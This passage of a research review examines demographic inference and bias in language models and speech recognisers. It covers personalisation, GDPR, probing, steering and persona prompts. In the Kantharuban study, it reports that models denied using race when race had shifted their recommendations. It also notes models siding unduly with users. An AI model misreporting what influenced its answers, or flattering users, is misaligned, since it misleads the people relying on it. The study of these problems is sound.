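There is less evidence of allocational harm. Fuentes and Mueller found no significant differences in hiring by race or gender, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found only small gaps between groups in salary advice. Advice also doesn't allocate anything by itself, though *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) notes that an allocational harm can follow from an output either directly or only after a further step. GPT-5's career advice, which changed with the user's favourite sport, could lead to such harm indirectly, if people acted on it.

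The best evidence on quality of service is Yang's finding that models reason slightly less accurately about problems written in African American English. The low competence readings for that dialect are consistent with this finding, but nobody has shown that they cause the lower accuracy.

### Personalisation or discrimination?

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) separates fairness to a chatbot's user from fairness to people a system ranks, such as loan applicants. Fairness to users is the harder question because a user sometimes wants the chatbot to take race into account, whereas a lender has no good reason to guess an applicant's race.

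For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven models about 120,000 artificial requests for suggestions of American universities, or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some of the imaginary users stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), some only hinted at it through dialect or interests, and some gave no clue. The researchers then asked the model whether race had influenced its answer. The table gives the average share of residents who belonged to the user's group in the neighbourhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended.

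| User | No clue to race | Clue, and the model denied using race | Clue, and the model acknowledged using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42.6% | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| Black | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Hispanic | 32.6% | 38.7% | 47.2% |
| Asian | 9.9% | 12.9% | 17.5% |

The large changes in the last column mostly concern users who had stated their race and had arguably asked for such changes, while the smaller changes in the middle column mostly concern users who had only hinted at it. Kantharuban and colleagues say that the models obfuscate the role of race. This suggests more than the data show, because nobody, including a model rereading its own answer, could detect a shift from 12.5% to 17.1% in a single list of neighbourhoods. But a user who asks about the role of race still gets a misleading reply.

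There is a strong argument against acting on hints about a user's race in housing. American cities have a history of redlining, which denied minority residents homes and services outside certain areas, so a chatbot shouldn't assume that people want to live among their own race. The chatbot may also guess a user's race wrongly, since anyone can enjoy Japanese films.

A model that ignores identity, however, falls back on its defaults. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that these suit white users best, because white users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. The shares in the table aren't enough to show this, since even a random list of neighbourhoods in these cities would have more white than Asian residents. In a more persuasive example, the model suggested historically Black colleges to a Black student when the student's race was clear, and prestigious, historically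 white institutions when it wasn't.

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), which tests speech models, treats adapting to a speaker's age or gender as appropriate only when the user explicitly asks. This protects people from guesses, but a user who asks may still get a stereotype. When Black users stated their race, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities, while those recommended by Gemini 1.5 Pro contained over half. People may also ask for stereotypes. Many participants in *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) wanted AI companions with a racial identity to behave distinctively, and one expected an Asian companion to be more polite.

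Information about the individual is usually a better basis for personalisation than group membership. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles made models' answers more stereotyped, and that people's real conversation history partly offset this. For example, when a chatbot recommends a neighbourhood, a person's stated wish for a quiet street and a short commute is more useful than their race.

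### If the association is accurate, is it a bias?

In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, the probes' gender scores for jobs closely followed the share of women in each job. One view is that this is simply knowledge, and that only its use can wrong anyone. A model without it couldn't explain why nursing unions have mostly female members, or flag a shortlist for a nursing job that contained suspiciously few women.

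Attempts to suppress a model's knowledge of group differences can make it less accurate. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed were based on treating groups identically. They wrote 16,000 questions, and in half of them the correct answer distinguishes between groups. In one, the model must choose whether a shop with a no-hats rule could forbid a baseball cap or a hijab at an interview. American law protects the hijab. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising real differences. One model had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be unbiased it answered that neither men nor women were.

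The opposing view focuses on the people for whom an accurate average is wrong. If a job is 60% female, a model that assumes everyone in it is a woman will be wrong about every man. It will also treat a 60% majority as 100%, so its outputs can be badly skewed even if its activations contain the correct percentage.

Such guesses can also reinforce themselves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that build profiles of their users, warns that stereotypes can shape an early profile and that filtering then stabilises it. If a job site shows a woman only care work, she can click on nothing else, and the site will have no evidence that she wants other jobs.

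Wang, Phan and colleagues distinguish descriptive questions, about how the world is, from normative ones, about how it should be. The share of nurses who are women, for example, doesn't settle whom a hospital should hire. An accurate association is therefore best described as knowledge unless it overrides evidence about an individual or influences a decision where it doesn't belong. Stereotypes overrode such evidence when Llama's probe classified women as men for discussing stereotypically male topics, even though the women had stated their gender. Llama's own answers mostly didn't make this error.

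Ignoring base rates isn't necessarily fairer. The vision-language models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested predicted that most babysitters were men. Using the workforce's actual gender ratio would have corrected this error.

A rank correlation like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's also doesn't prove that a model's representation matches the workforce. The correlation would be perfect even if the model represented jobs that are 40%, 50% and 60% female as 5%, 50% and 95% female. Showing a match would require comparing the sizes of the differences as well as the order.

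### Inferences that users never agreed to

A user who asks for help with a sick-leave email may reveal something about their health, their job and their relationship with their manager. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, use this example to distinguish memory, which holds facts the user supplied, from inference, which goes beyond them. Deleting a stored fact doesn't necessarily remove the conclusions a system has drawn from it.

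Researchers asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to export their conversations, used a separate program to draw inferences from them, and had the participants rate 215 of those inferences. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and participants were more often curious than upset. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and the 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.7.

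Comfort also depended on who would use an inference, averaging 3.75 for the chatbot company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. The participants were a small group willing to take part in a study of their own chat histories, so the general public may be less comfortable. The program also showed what a model could infer when told to, which may be more than ChatGPT infers in ordinary use.

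Persistent memory adds the risk that information from one setting will turn up in another. *InferPriv* (2026) tests how assistants with sensitive facts about a user in memory write routine messages that don't require those facts. The assistant may reveal the user's illness or religion through indirect clues without ever mentioning it.

European law restricts some of these inferences. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The prohibition also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent. Gender, age and income aren't on the list, but the regulation's general rules still apply to them.

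The Court of Justice of the European Union read this prohibition broadly in 2022, in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required certain officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counts as processing sensitive data because the name can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation.

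By the same reasoning, a company that infers a user's ethnicity from dialect and stores the result is probably processing sensitive data, even if the user never mentioned ethnicity. It's less clear whether the ruling covers activations that exist only while the model writes a reply. The case concerned published names, from which any reader could make the inference, but extracting ethnicity from 4,096 activation values requires a probe.

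### When the audit creates risks of its own

A probe that checks whether a model infers race can also be used to infer people's race. If a company ran a probe with 94% accuracy on a million users, it would mislabel 60,000 of them, and the correct labels could be just as dangerous if someone misused them. Auditors can reduce this risk by testing consenting volunteers or artificial messages, and by reporting only group averages.

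Many probes also use crude categories, sorting people into male and female, or Black and White, and cannot represent anyone else. An audit that uses only two gender categories can't detect that a model treats non-binary users badly. According to the review of sociotechnical harms, automatic classification can make such categories seem natural and fixed.

Much of the data comes from the United States as well. Kantharuban and colleagues used four American racial groups, and four of the eight benchmarks in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* are explicitly based on the American context. A model that passes these tests could still mistreat people because of their caste or a regional accent that means nothing to Americans.

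### Steering speech recognisers

If a model works badly for one group, an obvious remedy is to steer its activations towards those of a group it works better for. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried this with the speech recognisers Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Their accuracy often differed widely between groups. For example, HuBERT got 12.0% of words wrong for native Spanish speakers reading an English passage and 3.3% for native English speakers.

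The researchers used either a probe's weights or the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction. They added this direction at one layer, only for recordings from the group with more errors, then measured the word error rate and a probe's reading at the next layer.

| Model and direction | Recordings classified as the target group | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2, male to female | 8.1% → 99.9% | 36.76% → 36.88% |
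| Whisper, male to female | 5.5% → 99.9% | 12.81% → 12.57% |
| HuBERT, teenagers to people in their forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | 27.62% → 27.18% |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English speakers | 2.8% → 47.2% | 11.96% → 11.27% |

In Wav2Vec2, steering changed the probe's reading almost completely, but recognition became slightly worse. Later layers seem to have undone the change, because by the last layer the share classified as female was 40.6% with steering and 39.7% without. This can't fully explain why steering didn't help more, because in Whisper the shift persisted to the last layer and errors still fell by only 0.24 points.

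The best result, for Spanish speakers, closed about 8% of the gap and came from only 36 recordings. Bourrel and colleagues chose the 22 settings they report in detail after a wider search, so even these small gains may be partly luck. A likely reason for the failure is that the errors come from particular sounds, and adding the same numbers at every moment of a recording does little to help the model tell those sounds apart.

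The method would also be awkward to deploy, because someone would have to collect or guess each speaker's age, gender or native language before the recogniser started.

### Giving the model a kinder personality

A persona prompt, which tells a model to act as someone with certain traits, is much easier to apply than steering. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested whether more agreeable or honest personas are also fairer. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 twelve personas, one high and one low in each of six personality traits, and ran three tests of bias.

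In one test, the models answered questions that a text left open, such as which of two people had failed to understand something. The right answer was always "unknown". The bias score simplifies to

100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / questions

Without a persona, GPT-4o-mini had a bias score of 0 for gender and race but 70 for physical appearance. No persona reduced bias consistently across categories, and some made it much worse. Llama with a dishonest persona scored 100 for physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The scores quoted in the paper are all consistent with about 30 questions per category, so a single answer would change a score by more than three points.

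Feng and colleagues also measured how positively the models wrote about different groups. Personas mostly changed the overall tone without changing the gaps between groups. For instance, if a cheerful persona raises a model's average tone from 0.2 to 0.4 for one group and from 0.5 to 0.7 for another, the writing is friendlier but the gap is still 0.3. The few reliable changes in the gaps went in both directions. An agreeable persona narrowed GPT-4o-mini's gap between racial groups by 0.11, for example, while some other personas widened the gap between religious groups by about 0.1.

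The third test asked models to pair words for groups with positive or negative words. All three models were already close to the maximum bias score of 1, and personas rarely changed this. Feng and colleagues conclude that persona prompts redistribute bias instead of reducing it. This fits some of the results, but in the tests of tone and word pairs, personas usually made no reliable difference. The study also used only short trait descriptions, so stronger prompts or further training might still reduce bias.

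### Side effects of steering

A method that did reduce bias might still damage something else. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 18 datasets on topics from bias to political views. They measured effectiveness as the share of the remaining gap that steering closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

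Raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84 therefore counts as 20%. Steering against bias never reached 20%. One reason may be that the models already scored well, so mostly hard cases remained.

The side effects of steering against bias were hard to predict. It changed how often Gemma and Qwen made false or unsupported statements. In Qwen, one version reduced stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions but made the model worse at rejecting toxic statements about groups. Across all the kinds of steering studied, social behaviours such as flattery changed most and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only reasoning could easily miss the damage.

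Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the problem they wanted to fix. This worked fairly well for other targets but badly for bias, because questions about bias looked too much like ordinary requests, so the steering switched on when it shouldn't have.

### What a user profile costs

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond when given personal information about a user. They asked 13 models questions accompanied by a user profile, excerpts from past conversations, both or neither. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, gender, health and economic status.

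In another attempted remedy, the model first assesses whether it needs the personal information and then answers. The table gives scores out of 100, where higher is better.

| Measure and model | No personal information | Profile and memory | With the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 15.6 | 91.0 |
| Including useful options, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0 | 30.6 | 38.9 |
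| Including useful options, GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5 | 39.1 | 45.4 |
| Not siding unduly with the user, GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 20.3 | 48.0 |

The extra step removed most of the irrelevant details but restored few of the missing options. A user who saw no mention of their age or gender might wrongly conclude that neither had affected the advice.

Some of the drop in useful options may be harmless. The researchers scored each answer against a pool of about 20 suggestions per question, drawn from answers to many different users, so an answer with five well-chosen ideas would score poorly. It is more worrying that the chance of leaving out a useful option varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. If two people would benefit from the same suggestion but a stereotype keeps one of them from receiving it, that is a quality-of-service harm, and neither is likely to notice.

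### Remove the information, limit its use or show it?

Removing information about an attribute makes most sense when a system ranks people and has no legitimate use for that attribute. Even then, complete removal is hard. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations, a newly fitted classifier still treated women and men differently within professions. In a chatbot, removal would also take away information that users want the model to use, and steering towards "no information" mostly failed. Leaving identity out of the prompt is easier, but the user then gets whatever the model does by default.

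Limiting how a model uses a fact about a user suits chatbots better, because the same fact can be welcome in one request and harmful in another. A company could allow a model to consider a user's age when it suggests music but not when it suggests a salary. It could then check whether the model follows the rule by replaying the same conversation under different names and comparing the answers, as *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* does. This doesn't require reading activations, but it can only catch problems with the cues and tasks it tests. Shan and Mueller removed selected features, which suggests that use can also be limited inside the model.

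Showing people what a system has inferred about them, as the TalkTuner dashboard does, lets them find mistakes that no auditor would. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to correct wrong inferences, such as one that treated a single request as a habit, and to restrict who could use the accurate ones. Both kinds of control require work from the user and depend on an accurate display. A correction also has to change the model's answers. In Bourrel and colleagues' experiments, a probe's reading changed almost completely while the output barely changed, so a dashboard could show a corrected profile while the model kept giving the old advice.
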